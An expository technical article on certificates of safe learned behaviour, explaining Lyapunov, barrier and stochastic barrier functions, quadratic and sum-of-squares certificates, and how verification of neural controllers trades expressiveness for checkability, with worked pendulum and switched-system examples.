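# Trading expressiveness for checkability in certificates of safe learned behavior

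## What is a safety certificate, and what does it take to check one?

A safety certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system. If those numbers satisfy certain inequalities, the function proves that the system will stay out of danger or will settle where its designers want it. The system may be a robot, a drone, a satellite or anything else whose motion engineers can describe with equations. The oldest kind of certificate, the Lyapunov function, is more than a century old and has a new use now that engineers let neural networks control machines. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues note in *Hyperlyve* (2026) that a machine controlled by a network can perform excellently and still behave in unexpected and sometimes catastrophic ways. With a certificate, engineers can prove something about such a machine without first explaining how the network arrives at its outputs.

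A certificate class is the family of functions searched for a certificate, such as all quadratics or all neural networks of a given size. The expressiveness of a class is the range of functions it contains. A more expressive class is more likely to contain a valid certificate for a difficult system, but its members are usually harder to check, and a certificate must be checked before it can establish that the system is safe.

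### A pendulum and a neural network

Picture a pendulum that a motor at the pivot has to keep balanced upright. Its state is a pair of numbers, the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω. Its dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, write them as

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = (g/L) sin θ − (b/mL²) ω + u/(mL²)

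where m is the mass, L the length, b the friction, g the strength of gravity and u the torque of the motor. A controller is a rule that picks u from the state. Here it is a neural network with two inputs and one output. Once the network's formula replaces u in the equations, no free choice remains, and the starting state fixes the whole future. Engineers call the result the closed loop, and write it dx/dt = f(x), with x for the state.

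A specification is the statement to prove about the closed loop. It consists of the model f, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. A safety claim might be that a pendulum that starts within 10 degrees of upright, nearly at rest, never leans more than 45 degrees. A stability claim would be that the pendulum returns to upright and stays there.

Simulation cannot settle either claim because there are infinitely many starting states. In *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, the thesis that developed barrier certificates, Prajna (2005) points out that simulation alone may miss bad behaviour. An alternative is to compute the set of all states the system can reach, but this is difficult for nonlinear systems. Certificates avoid both simulation and computing this set.

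### Lyapunov functions

Put the target state at the origin. A Lyapunov function V is a certificate of stability that meets three conditions:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state
- ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every other state

By the chain rule, ∇V(x)·f(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The method works because this rate depends only on the present state, so one can evaluate it without solving the equations of motion. People often picture V as energy that a system loses to friction.

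Suppose the conditions hold throughout some region D around the target. We can then choose a level c low enough that the set of states with V ≤ c is bounded and lies inside D. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c, and V only falls. V therefore approaches some limit. If that limit were above zero, the trajectory would stay among states where V falls by at least some fixed positive rate, and V would eventually drop below zero, which is impossible. So V tends to zero and the state tends to the target.

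The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. The argument proves that the set V ≤ c lies in this region. It does not prove that all of D does, though people do make that mistake. A trajectory can start near the edge of D, move so that V falls, and still leave D for states nobody has checked.

Systems that move in discrete steps need a little more care because they can jump over a boundary. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) first verify that V decreases at each step from states in a box. They then take a larger box that contains every state the system can reach from the smaller one in a single step, and find the lowest value c* that V takes in the shell between the two. Their test cases include a pendulum with a neural controller.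 For any level c below c*, the system can't leave the part of the smaller box where V is at most c. A jump out of the box would land in the shell, where V is at least c*, but V starts below c* and decreases with each step.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate B proves safety. Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, state the conditions as follows:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
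- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- ∇B(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 at every state in the region of interest

B never increases along a trajectory within the region, so a trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 never reaches an unsafe state, where B > 0. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses a common variant that requires B to decrease strictly, but only where B = 0. This is enough because a trajectory would have to pass through B = 0 to reach an unsafe state.

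Prajna and Rantzer also give a toy version without calculus. A system has four states, with arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. It starts in state 1, and state 4 is unsafe. A barrier would give each state a number that never rises along an arrow, with the number at 4 higher than the number at 1. No such numbers exist, because the number at 4 can be no higher than the number at 2, which can be no higher than the number at 1. The path 1, 2, 4 does reach the unsafe state. If the last arrow instead runs from 4 to 2, the values 0, 0, 0, 1 work for states 1 to 4. Anyone can check them by looking at each arrow once, without tracing paths.

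A continuous system has no finite list of arrows to check. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can still be checked by hand. The system has two state variables and a controller that pushes each towards zero. The starting set is a disc of radius 0.6 around the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). With the same sign convention as above, the barrier is B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, which is zero on the unit circle. On the starting disc, B is at most 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. Every point in the unsafe disc is at least 2√2 − 1 ≈ 1.83 from the origin, so B is at least 2.3 there.

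The crossing condition takes more work. On the unit circle, the controller's push contributes at least 1 to the rate at which B falls, the damping contributes something that is never negative, and the remaining cross term takes away at most 0.7. So B falls at a rate of at least 0.3 at every point of the circle, and no trajectory gets out. (Cao and colleagues also check that the controller's output stays within the limits of the actuator.)

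### When the system is noisy

If every step adds Gaussian noise to the state, an arbitrarily large kick is always possible, and no certificate can promise safety outright. Given unlimited time, such a system will leave a bounded safe set with probability one. What one can prove is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps N. A stochastic barrier function does this, and Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions*, list its conditions for two constants η and β:

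- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state
- B(x) ≤ η at every starting state
- from every safe state x, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x) + β

The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least 1 − (η + βN).

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) derives the bound by working backwards from the last step. With no steps left, the probability of failure is 1 at an unsafe state and 0 at a safe one, and B is at least that large everywhere. With one step left, the probability of failure from a safe state x is at most the expected value of B at the next state, which is at most B(x) + β. With two steps left, averaging this new bound over the possible next states gives at most B(x) + 2β. Each further step adds another β. A starting state has B at most η and N steps to go, so its probability of failure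 is at most η + βN.

Their running example is a random walk on a line. Each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, the safe set runs from −1 to 1, and the walk starts between −0.25 and 0.25. The function B(x) = x² is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. Its largest value on the starting set is η = 0.25² = 0.0625. The expected value of (x + noise)² is x² plus the variance of the noise, so the expected increase in B per step is β = 0.01 at every state. The walk therefore stays safe for N = 10 steps with probability at least 1 − (η + Nβ) = 1 − (0.0625 + 0.1) = 0.8375.

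The true probability is 0.9884, about 15 percentage points above the bound the certificate proves. This gap is the certificate's conservatism. For a Lyapunov function, the corresponding gap is the part of the region of attraction outside the set V ≤ c. Laurenti and Lahijanian trace the conservatism of stochastic barriers to the choice of B and to the constant β, the largest expected increase in B anywhere in the safe set, which the bound counts at every step. Setting B to 1 on unsafe states and 0 on safe ones does not remove the conservatism, even though this B matches the two sets exactly. A walk at the edge of the safe set has about an even chance of stepping out, so β would be about 0.5, and over ten steps the bound would drop to zero.

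### Finding, checking and trusting the checker

None of these proofs depends on where the function came from. A person may guess it, an optimiser may compute it, or a neural network may learn it. Cao and colleagues use a language model to propose it. Finding a certificate is therefore separate from checking it, and the method for finding one can be unreliable as long as the checker rejects its mistakes.

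Cao and colleagues split the check into two proofs. The first shows that the inequalities imply safety for all systems of a given kind, and the second shows that a particular function meets the inequalities. They proved the general theorems in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. For the particular function, they use SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true, and turn to Lean where the solvers fail. In the unit-circle example, the solvers settled three of the four conditions. The fourth, the crossing condition, contains a cosine. The only solver that could handle it reached its 30-second limit, and the language model then proved the condition in Lean on its third attempt.

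*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) contains a Lyapunov theorem in Lean that covers continuous, discrete and mixed systems. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes a checking program that was proved sound once, in Lean, and that anyone can then run on certificates from sources they do not trust. The program is compiled for speed, so the trusted checker, meaning everything that has to be right, also includes the Lean compiler.

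### Why a small training loss is not a proof

Training a neural network to be a certificate involves picking many states at random and penalising the network wherever an inequality fails. Dawson and colleagues used 10,000 states for their pendulum. The average penalty is the training loss. When it reaches zero, the inequalities hold at the sampled states, but the proofs above need them to hold at every state. The system could still become unsafe by passing through states between the samples where an inequality fails, so Dawson and colleagues describe zero loss as statistical evidence rather than a guarantee.

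Samples can support a proof if one also knows how fast the quantity in the inequality can change between states. The grid spacing depends on this rate and on the slack, the margin by which the inequality holds at its tightest point. Suppose the quantity changes by at most 10 per unit of distance and the inequality holds with a margin of 0.01 at every grid point. The inequality then also holds within 0.001 of each grid point, so neighbouring points can be 0.002 apart. At that spacing, a square with sides of length 2 needs a million points, and a six-dimensional box with the same side length needs 10¹⁸.

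Slack is particularly difficult with Lyapunov functions, because their decrease shrinks to zero as the state nears the target. Both Yarbrough and colleagues and Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the target from the check, partly because of rounding error. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that such a check does not prove convergence to the target itself.

Another approach is to compute the loss over whole sets of states instead of single points, as in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026). More often, training and verification alternate. The verifier searches for states where the candidate certificate fails, and training continues with those states added to the data.

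### What a verifier can promise

A verifier is sound if every certificate it accepts is valid, and complete if it accepts every valid certificate, given enough time. A safety proof requires soundness but not completeness, and many verifiers give up completeness to save time.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the state space into cells and estimate the most V could increase in one step from each cell. The exact maximum is hard to compute, so they replace the nonlinear dynamics with linear upper and lower bounds, which can overestimate the maximum but never underestimate it. If the estimate is negative, V decreases throughout the cell. If it is positive, the certificate may be wrong or the bounds may be too loose, and the result doesn't show which.

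Yarbrough and colleagues give a test that is sound and complete, if rounding is ignored, for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the state space. The test checks every piece, and there can be very many. They prove that checking a Lyapunov function of this kind is co-NP-complete. Roughly, a single bad state refutes a candidate and is quick to confirm, but no known method can always establish in reasonable time that there is no bad state. Checking only that V is positive is already this hard, but it becomes easy if the corners of all the pieces are given, because one then only has to evaluate V at each corner. The time and memory needed to verify that a certificate meets its inequalities everywhere therefore depend on what is supplied with the certificate as well as on the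 certificate itself.

### Why a larger class is not simply better

Prajna and Rantzer proved that a barrier certificate exists if and only if the system is safe, under technical conditions that, among other things, rule out points of rest inside the region. But the theorem covers all continuously differentiable functions, and nobody can search them all. We therefore can't infer anything about safety from a failed search among quadratics, because a certificate may well exist outside that class.

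The argument for expressive classes is that adding functions to a class cannot remove the certificates it already contains, so the best certificate in the larger class is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. But a search may not find that certificate, and a verifier may not be able to confirm it.

Laurenti and Lahijanian report the bounds that existing tools found for the random walk. A search over polynomials of degree 4 proved a safety probability of 0.8275, and a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units proved 0.802. Both are below the 0.8375 obtained by hand with x². A search over polynomials of degree 2 proved only 0.001, although x² is a polynomial of degree 2, so the search must be at fault, not the class of polynomials. The random walk has only one state variable, and Laurenti and Lahijanian note that the work of proving a neural stochastic barrier valid grows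 exponentially with the number of state variables.

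## What can a quadratic certificate prove?

The function x², which gave the best bound for the random walk, is a quadratic. With several state variables, a quadratic certificate has the form V(x) = xᵀPx. Here x is the list of state variables written as a column, xᵀ is the same list written as a row, and P is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per variable. For two variables, with P = [[p, q], [q, r]] written row by row,

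V(x) = p x₁² + 2q x₁x₂ + r x₂².

When V is positive away from the target, the states with V ≤ c form an ellipse centred on the target, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two variables. A quadratic in six variables has 21 coefficients, so the certificate fits on a line or two.

### Every stable linear system has one

Suppose the closed loop is linear, dx/dt = Ax. By the product rule, V changes at the rate xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x. So V is a Lyapunov function exactly when

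P ≻ 0 and AᵀP + PA ≺ 0.

The first condition means that xᵀPx is positive at every nonzero x, and the second that the rate is negative at every such x. Engineers call the second condition a linear matrix inequality because the entries of P appear in it only linearly. The average of two valid matrices P is therefore also valid. We can search for a valid P efficiently with a semidefinite program, which is a convex optimisation problem whose unknown is a matrix.

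Checking a given P is easier still. A symmetric matrix is positive definite exactly when its leading principal minors, the determinants of its top-left blocks of size 1, 2 and so on up to the full matrix, are all positive. For P = [[3/2, 1/2], [1/2, 1]] they are 3/2 and (3/2)(1) − (1/2)(1/2) = 5/4, so P passes. A symmetric matrix is negative definite exactly when the matrix with all its signs flipped passes the same test. If the entries are fractions, every step is exact, and computing a few determinants is enough to check the condition for infinitely many states.

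*Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (Liberzon, 2023) gives a formula that produces such a P for every stable linear system. In its simplest case, V(x) is the squared distance from the target, integrated over the whole future of the trajectory that starts at x. The integral is finite because a stable linear system approaches its target exponentially fast, and it is quadratic in x because each future state is a linear function of the starting state. As the system moves along the trajectory, the part already travelled drops out of the integral, so V falls at the rate |x|². In practice, one finds P by solving AᵀP + PA = −I, a set of linear equations for the entries of P, instead of computing the integral.

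### A pendulum by hand

Nonlinear systems come with no such guarantee, but a quadratic can still prove something about them. Take a pendulum that hangs from its pivot, with friction and no motor. Let x₁ be the angle from straight down, in radians, and x₂ the angular velocity, in units that make all the constants equal to 1:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = −sin x₁ − x₂

Near the bottom, sin x₁ is close to x₁, so the system is approximately linear, with A = [[0, 1], [−1, −1]]. The equation AᵀP + PA = −I reduces to −2q = −1, p − q − r = 0 and 2q − 2r = −1. Its solution is the matrix P tested above, so V(x) = (3/2)x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂².

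For the real pendulum, V changes at the rate

V̇ = −|x|² + (x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁ − sin x₁).

The last term is the error from treating sin x₁ as x₁. In size, its first factor is at most √5·|x|, and its second is at most |x₁|³/6, which is at most x₁²|x|/6. So when x₁² < 6/√5, or within about 94 degrees of the bottom, the error is smaller than |x|² and V̇ is negative away from the origin.

As before, the proof covers only a set V < c that fits inside this band. For a given x₁, V is smallest at x₂ = −x₁/2, where it equals (5/4)x₁². The ellipse V = c therefore first touches the edge of the band at c = (5/4)(6/√5) ≈ 3.35. Every trajectory that starts with V < 3.35 settles at the bottom.

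Most of what this proof misses is due to its rough error estimate, not to the choice of V. For each fixed x₁, V̇ is a quadratic in x₂, so one can compute exactly where it reaches zero. The lowest value of V at any such point is about 10.1, so the same V certifies the ellipse V < 10, which has three times the area. The true limits in the table come from taking trajectories that end balanced upright and tracing them backwards.

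| | Largest angle, released at rest | Largest velocity, starting at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| V < 3.35, estimate by hand | 85° | 1.8 |
| V < 10, exact V̇ | 148° | 3.2 |
| True region of attraction | 180° | 4.3 |

The pendulum's energy, x₂²/2 + 1 − cos x₁, is another possible certificate, though it needs an extra argument because the energy momentarily stops decreasing whenever the pendulum is at rest. It certifies every release from rest below 180 degrees, but only velocities up to 2 at the bottom. So neither function is better for all starting states.

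### Regions that no ellipse fits

If we count full turns of the pendulum, its region of attraction is a slanted strip that extends to infinity in two directions. A pendulum that starts several turns back, spinning forward at the right speed, loses just enough energy to come to rest at x₁ = 0. A bounded ellipse therefore always leaves out most of the region.

Symmetry also limits what a quadratic certificate can prove. Because V(x) = V(−x), an ellipsoid around the target that contains x also contains −x. If a robot recovers from a push to the left but falls when pushed equally hard to the right, no quadratic certificate covers either push.

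*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) measures such a gap for a PID controller, a standard industrial design, whose three learned gains are the weights of a very small network. The best certified set contains 88.4% of randomly drawn starting states, although only 0.52% of the starts diverge in simulation. For a second controller, the certified set contains 99.99% of the starts and none diverge, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the system. The paper attributes the gap to the conservatism of quadratics, but some of it may come from the search, which varied only the diagonal entries of the matrix Q in AᵀP + PA = −Q.

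### Putting a neural network inside the inequality

A neural controller's nonlinearity comes entirely from its activations, the simple functions that its units apply to their inputs. In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) replaced the activations with quadratic inequalities that relate each unit's input to its output. Anything proved from the inequalities alone also holds for the original network, because the network satisfies them.

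Suppose a system has one state variable, x, and its next state is 1.5x − w, where w = tanh(x) is the output of a one-unit controller. Without the controller, the state would grow by half at every step. The graph of tanh lies between the horizontal axis and the line w = x, so w(x − w) ≥ 0. But w = 0 also satisfies this inequality and lets the state grow, so the inequality alone cannot prove that the system is stable.

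If x is restricted to the range from −1 to 1, tanh(x) lies between 0.76x and x. The next state then lies between 0.5x and 0.74x, so V(x) = x² decreases. The same argument works for any range short of about ±1.9, where 1.5x − tanh(x) equals x and the state does not change. In this small example, the local inequality therefore proves the entire region of attraction.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, extended the argument to whole networks. Suppose that the target is the origin and that unit i has input vᵢ and output wᵢ, with its activation between lines of slope αᵢ and βᵢ. Give each unit a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and require

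V(next state) − V(x) + Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero, treating the outputs w as free variables. For the actual network, every term in the sum is at least zero, so V must fall. If the machine under control is linear, its next state and all the inputs vᵢ are linear in x and w. The left side is then a single quadratic in x and w, and the requirement is a linear matrix inequality in P and the weights λᵢ. A semidefinite program can find both.

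The slopes αᵢ and βᵢ are valid only while the units' inputs stay within assumed limits. Yin and colleagues pick limits for the first layer, use them to compute the limits for later layers, and add further matrix inequalities that keep the ellipsoid inside the region where the first-layer limits hold. Narrow limits give tight slopes but leave little room for the ellipsoid, so Yin and colleagues suggest trying a range of values and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

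The method was tested on an inverted pendulum whose controller has two layers of 32 tanh units and was trained by reinforcement learning. The proof bounds the pendulum's own nonlinearity in the same way as the controller's. For angles up to 0.73 radians (about 42 degrees), θ − sin θ lies between 0 and 0.087θ. The proof therefore covers the nonlinear pendulum, but only within those angles.

### What the replacement loses

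Once the outputs w are free variables, the proof has to cover combinations of outputs that no single input to the network can produce. If one of these combinations would make the system unstable, the proof fails even though the real controller works. Fazlyab and colleagues measured the effect on a simpler task, bounding the output of random ReLU networks over a box of inputs. With one hidden layer, the average bound was 1.12 against a true maximum of 1.07, and with two it was 2.52 against 2.04. They report no exact values for deeper networks because the exact method becomes too slow. At five layers, their bound rose to 219, while a faster method based on linear programming gave 3,005.

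Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that these relaxations become looser as the set of input states grows. One remedy is to split the set into smaller cells and analyse each separately, which takes more computation.

Another remedy is to describe the activations more precisely. Yin and colleagues did this for a neural controller that keeps a car in its lane at 28 metres per second, by constraining the slope of each activation between one time step and the next. This raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the certified set became about 1.85 times as large. But the semidefinite program needs an extra state variable for every unit in the network. Fazlyab and colleagues found that linking pairs of units also tightens the bounds, but the number of unknowns then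 grows with the square of the number of units.

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the sharpest possible quadratic description of ReLU. Only ReLU and its reflection through the origin satisfy every constraint in the set. Quadratic forms cannot separate these two functions because a quadratic form takes the same value at a point and at its negative. In principle, then, the description of the activations need lose almost nothing. However, using the full set requires showing that certain matrices give non-negative values on all non-negative vectors. The researchers replace this requirement with a stronger one that a semidefinite program can handle, which reintroduces some conservatism.

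Work in 2025 and 2026 mostly applies the same idea to new problems. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) uses local slope limits to certify a neural controller for reaction-diffusion equations, which describe quantities that spread through space. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) reduces conservatism by checking candidate ellipsoids directly instead of relying on slope limits that hold everywhere. It also offers a linear certificate that is faster to compute but often proves less. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) uses quadratic constraints during training, so that the controller becomes easier to certify as it learns. It leaves for future work the constraints that link different time steps, which Yin and colleagues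 had used to analyse trained controllers.

### A stable system with no quadratic certificate

A quadratic certificate may not exist, even with a perfect description of the system. The standard examples are switched systems, which follow one of several rules and can change between them at any moment. They matter here because a ReLU controller is linear on each of many regions, so the system it controls changes rules whenever it crosses between them.

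Lecture slides from TU Delft give two matrices:

A₁ = [[−1, −1], [1, −1]] and A₂ = [[−1, −10], [1/10, −1]].

Each is stable alone, and the system stays stable however it switches between them. A quadratic certificate for arbitrary switching would need one P that satisfies the matrix inequality for both. (A constant contraction metric, a related certificate for nonlinear systems, likewise needs one P for many matrices.) Scaling P changes nothing, so let P = [[1, q], [q, r]]. The determinant test then requires

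- for A₁: r² − 6r + 1 < −8q²
- for A₂: r²/100 − 6r + 100 < −8q²

The right-hand sides are never positive, so the first inequality can hold only if r is between about 0.17 and 5.83, and the second only if r is between about 17.2 and 582.8. No r satisfies both, so no common quadratic exists.

The system is stable anyway. We can show this with an argument that Liberzon describes for the original example of this kind, which Dayawansa and Martin published in 1999. The worst case is an adversary who always picks the rule that pushes the state further outward. Both rules turn the state anticlockwise, and the adversary changes rule on two lines through the origin, where the two velocities point the same way. With the matrices above, in each half-turn the distance from the origin grows by a factor of about 2.3 under A₂, then shrinks under A₁ to 0.87 of what it was at the start. So even the worst trajectory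 spirals in, and every other trajectory stays inside it.

Replacing 10 and 1/10 in A₂ with k and 1/k, where k ≥ 1, shows how much quadratics miss. The worst-case spiral converges for k up to about 11.3, but a common quadratic exists only for k below 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.83, about half of that range. *Stability of uniformly bounded switched systems and Observability* (2012) examines the pair at k = 3 + 2√2 and finds a quadratic that never increases under either rule, but none that strictly decreases under both.

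The loss can also be large for systems that move in steps. *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions* (2018) discusses two matrices whose worst long-run growth factor per step is exactly 1, but a common quadratic can prove only that it is at most √2. If we multiply both matrices by a number γ, the system is stable for every γ below 1, but quadratics prove this only for γ below about 0.71. Polynomials of higher degree can close such gaps. *Common Polynomial Lyapunov Functions for Linear Switched Systems* (Mason, Boscain and Chitour, 2004) proved that every stable linear switched system has a polynomial certificate, though its degree may have to be very high.

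More information about the system can sometimes remove the need for a larger class of certificates. The TU Delft slides return to the same two matrices but fix the switching rule, so that A₂ applies only where x₁x₂ > 0 and A₁ applies everywhere else. Now x₁² + x₂² is a valid certificate, because A₂ pushes the state outward only where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, and the rule never applies A₂ there. Similarly, an inequality that limits the slope of a neural activation to a range also allows the slope to change arbitrarily within that range from step to step, which the real network may never do.

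### Simple certificates for complicated controllers

V has to decrease, but its formula need not resemble the controller's. A controller can respond differently in thousands of regions of the state space and still reduce the same quadratic at every step. Conversely, the two matrices above contain only eight numbers but have no common quadratic certificate.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, trained neural controllers together with their certificates and used plain quadratics for their three hardest tasks. One was a drone moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. In another, a drone had to hold its height using six lidar rays, and a second network estimated its state from the readings. The certificate for this task also covers the estimation errors, so it has eight variables and 36 coefficients. Training could shape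 the controller to suit the certificate, which isn't possible when the controller is already fixed. Yang and colleagues note that neural certificates can be more expressive, but quadratics are often easier to train and interpret.

The proofs were slow even though the certificate was short. Yang and colleagues wrote P in a form that guarantees V is positive, so that condition needed no checking. But the decrease condition compares V now with V one step later, and the later state depends on every network in the loop and on the drone's equations of motion. Their verifier computes guaranteed bounds layer by layer and splits the state space wherever the bounds are too loose. It took 1.1 hours for the first drone and 8.9 hours for the one with lidar. Checking that V decreases is a neural-network verification problem even when V is quadratic, and verifier developers now compete on such problems.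 *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark on the Lyapunov stability of a neural drone controller, in which a small ReLU network also replaces the drone's equations of motion.

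## What do sum-of-squares polynomials add, and what do they still miss?

An ellipse is a poor fit for a system whose trajectories run round something closer to a square. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, study such a system:

dx/dt = −s x³ + c y³

dy/dt = −c x³ − s y³

Here s = sin φ and c = cos φ for a fixed angle φ. If φ = 0, every trajectory circles forever on a curve x⁴ + y⁴ = constant, which looks like a square with rounded corners. If φ is between 0 and 180 degrees, V = x⁴ + y⁴ changes at the rate −4s(x⁶ + y⁶), so every trajectory winds inwards and V is a proof that the system is stable.

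Quadratics do worse, working only when φ is between about 19.5 and 160.5 degrees. The system looks the same after a quarter turn, so if any quadratic works, the average of its four rotated copies also works. That average is a multiple of x² + y², which decreases everywhere only for angles in that range. Smaller or larger angles require a certificate of higher degree.

The inequalities in this example are easy to check because even powers are never negative. Polynomial inequalities are usually harder to check. A few determinants are enough for a quadratic, but deciding whether a polynomial of degree 4 in many variables is ever negative is NP-hard. Sum-of-squares (SOS) programming instead tests whether the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is easier to decide, and any such sum is nonnegative.

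### Writing a polynomial as squares

Take p(x) = x⁴ − 2x³ − x² + 2x + 2. List the powers of x up to half its degree in a column, z = (1, x, x²), and look for a symmetric matrix Q with p = zᵀQz. Matching coefficients fixes most of Q. The term x² arises in two ways, as x·x and as 1·x², so one number t stays free:

Q = [[2, 1, t], [1, −1 − 2t, −1], [t, −1, 1]]

Such a Q is called a Gram matrix of p. Suppose Q is positive semidefinite, written Q ⪰ 0, which means that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Then p(x) = zᵀQz ≥ 0 for every x. Q also factors as LᵀL, so p = |Lz|², the sum of the squares of the entries of Lz. Conversely, every sum of squares has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix.

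With t = 0 the middle entry of Q is −1, so Q is not positive semidefinite. With t = −1 it is, and factoring it gives

p(x) = (x² − x − 1)² + 1².

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out. In fact every t from about −1.35 to −1 works.

Finding Q is a semidefinite program, since the coefficients of p impose linear equations on Q and the positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set. The coefficients of p may also be unknown, as long as they depend linearly on the unknowns being solved for. The coefficients of −V̇ = −∇V·f depend linearly on those of V because f is given. A semidefinite program can therefore search all polynomials V of a chosen degree for one such that V and −V̇ are both sums of squares. To keep V strictly positive away from the target, one can require V − ε|x|² to be a sum of squares for some small positive ε. The solver works in rounded decimals, so its Q reproduces the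 polynomial only approximately.

### Restricting the proof to a region

Most closed-loop systems are stable only near their target. For dx/dt = −x + x³, the function V = x² gives −V̇ = 2x² − 2x⁴, which is negative when |x| > 1 and so can't be a sum of squares. We want −V̇ ≥ 0 only for |x| ≤ 1, where g(x) = 1 − x² is at least zero.

To express this algebraically, we look for a multiplier, a sum of squares σ such that p − σg is also a sum of squares. Then p ≥ σg ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0. Elsewhere σg may be negative, so the bound doesn't rule out negative values of p. In the example, σ = 2x² makes p − σg exactly zero. The coefficients of σ enter linearly too, so the solver can find the multiplier and the certificate together. A barrier certificate uses separate multipliers for the starting states, the unsafe states and the region where B must not increase.

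The multiplier's degree matters. If σ in the example has to be a constant k, then p − kg contains the term −2x⁴, so it is negative for large x whatever k is. Shrinking the interval does not help.

*On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Amorese and Lahijanian, 2025) shows this limit on a system with two state variables, in which each step halves the state and adds Gaussian noise. In the harder test, which placed small obstacles close to the starting set, raising the barrier's degree from 16 to 28 left the proved probability of safety at about 0.30 when the multipliers had degree 12, but increased it from 0.303 to 0.412 when they had degree 24.

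### Searching for the controller as well

If the controller is also unknown, its coefficients multiply those of V in V̇, and the search is no longer convex, so the midpoint of two solutions may not be a solution. For example, pk ≤ 1 holds for (p, k) = (4, 1/4) and for (1/4, 4), but at their midpoint pk is about 4.5. Enlarging the set V ≤ c while V is still unknown causes the same problem, because V is then multiplied by the unknown σ.

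The usual workaround is to alternate between solving for everything else with V fixed and solving for V with everything else fixed. Each step is a semidefinite program, but the procedure needs a workable starting point and can stall at a mediocre solution. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, avoid alternating for controllers built from ratios of polynomials. They set the multiplier on the controller's defining equation to 1 and leave the equation's coefficients unknown, so no unknown multiplies another. A single program then returns both the controller and the certificate. Their examples are small, and the most realistic is an inverted pendulum with an uncertain length and noise in its velocity.

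### How fast the matrices grow

For a polynomial of degree 2d in n variables, z lists every product of variables of degree at most d. There are C(n+d, d) of these products, the number of ways to choose d things from n + d, so the Gram matrix has that many rows and columns.

| State variables | Degree | Side of Q | Distinct entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 28 | 406 |
| 6 | 8 | 210 | 22,155 |
| 12 | 8 | 1,820 | 1,657,110 |

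Standard methods for factoring a matrix take time proportional to the cube of its side length. This step therefore takes about 275,000 times as long for the last row as for the first, and a solver repeats it many times.

The table also understates the computation required, because −V̇ generally has a higher degree than V. With six variables, a V of degree 4 and dynamics of degree 3, −V̇ has degree 6 and its Gram matrix has side 84. Each multiplier adds another matrix. Checking a finished proof takes much less computation than finding one, since the checker only has to multiply out zᵀQz and test each matrix once.

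### Polynomials that are never negative but are not sums of squares

Hilbert proved in 1888 that every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares in only three cases: one variable, degree 2, and degree 4 in two variables. The standard counterexample is Motzkin's polynomial,

M(x, y) = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1.

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y² is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². Suppose M were a sum of squares. None of the polynomials being squared could contain x³, because M would then contain x⁶. Since M has no x⁴ term, they could not contain x² either, and since M has no x² term, they could not contain x. The same argument rules out y³, y² and y. This leaves only 1, xy, x²y and xy², and the only product of two of these that gives x²y² is xy times itself. The coefficient of x²y² in M would therefore be at least zero,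 but it is −3, so M is not a sum of squares.

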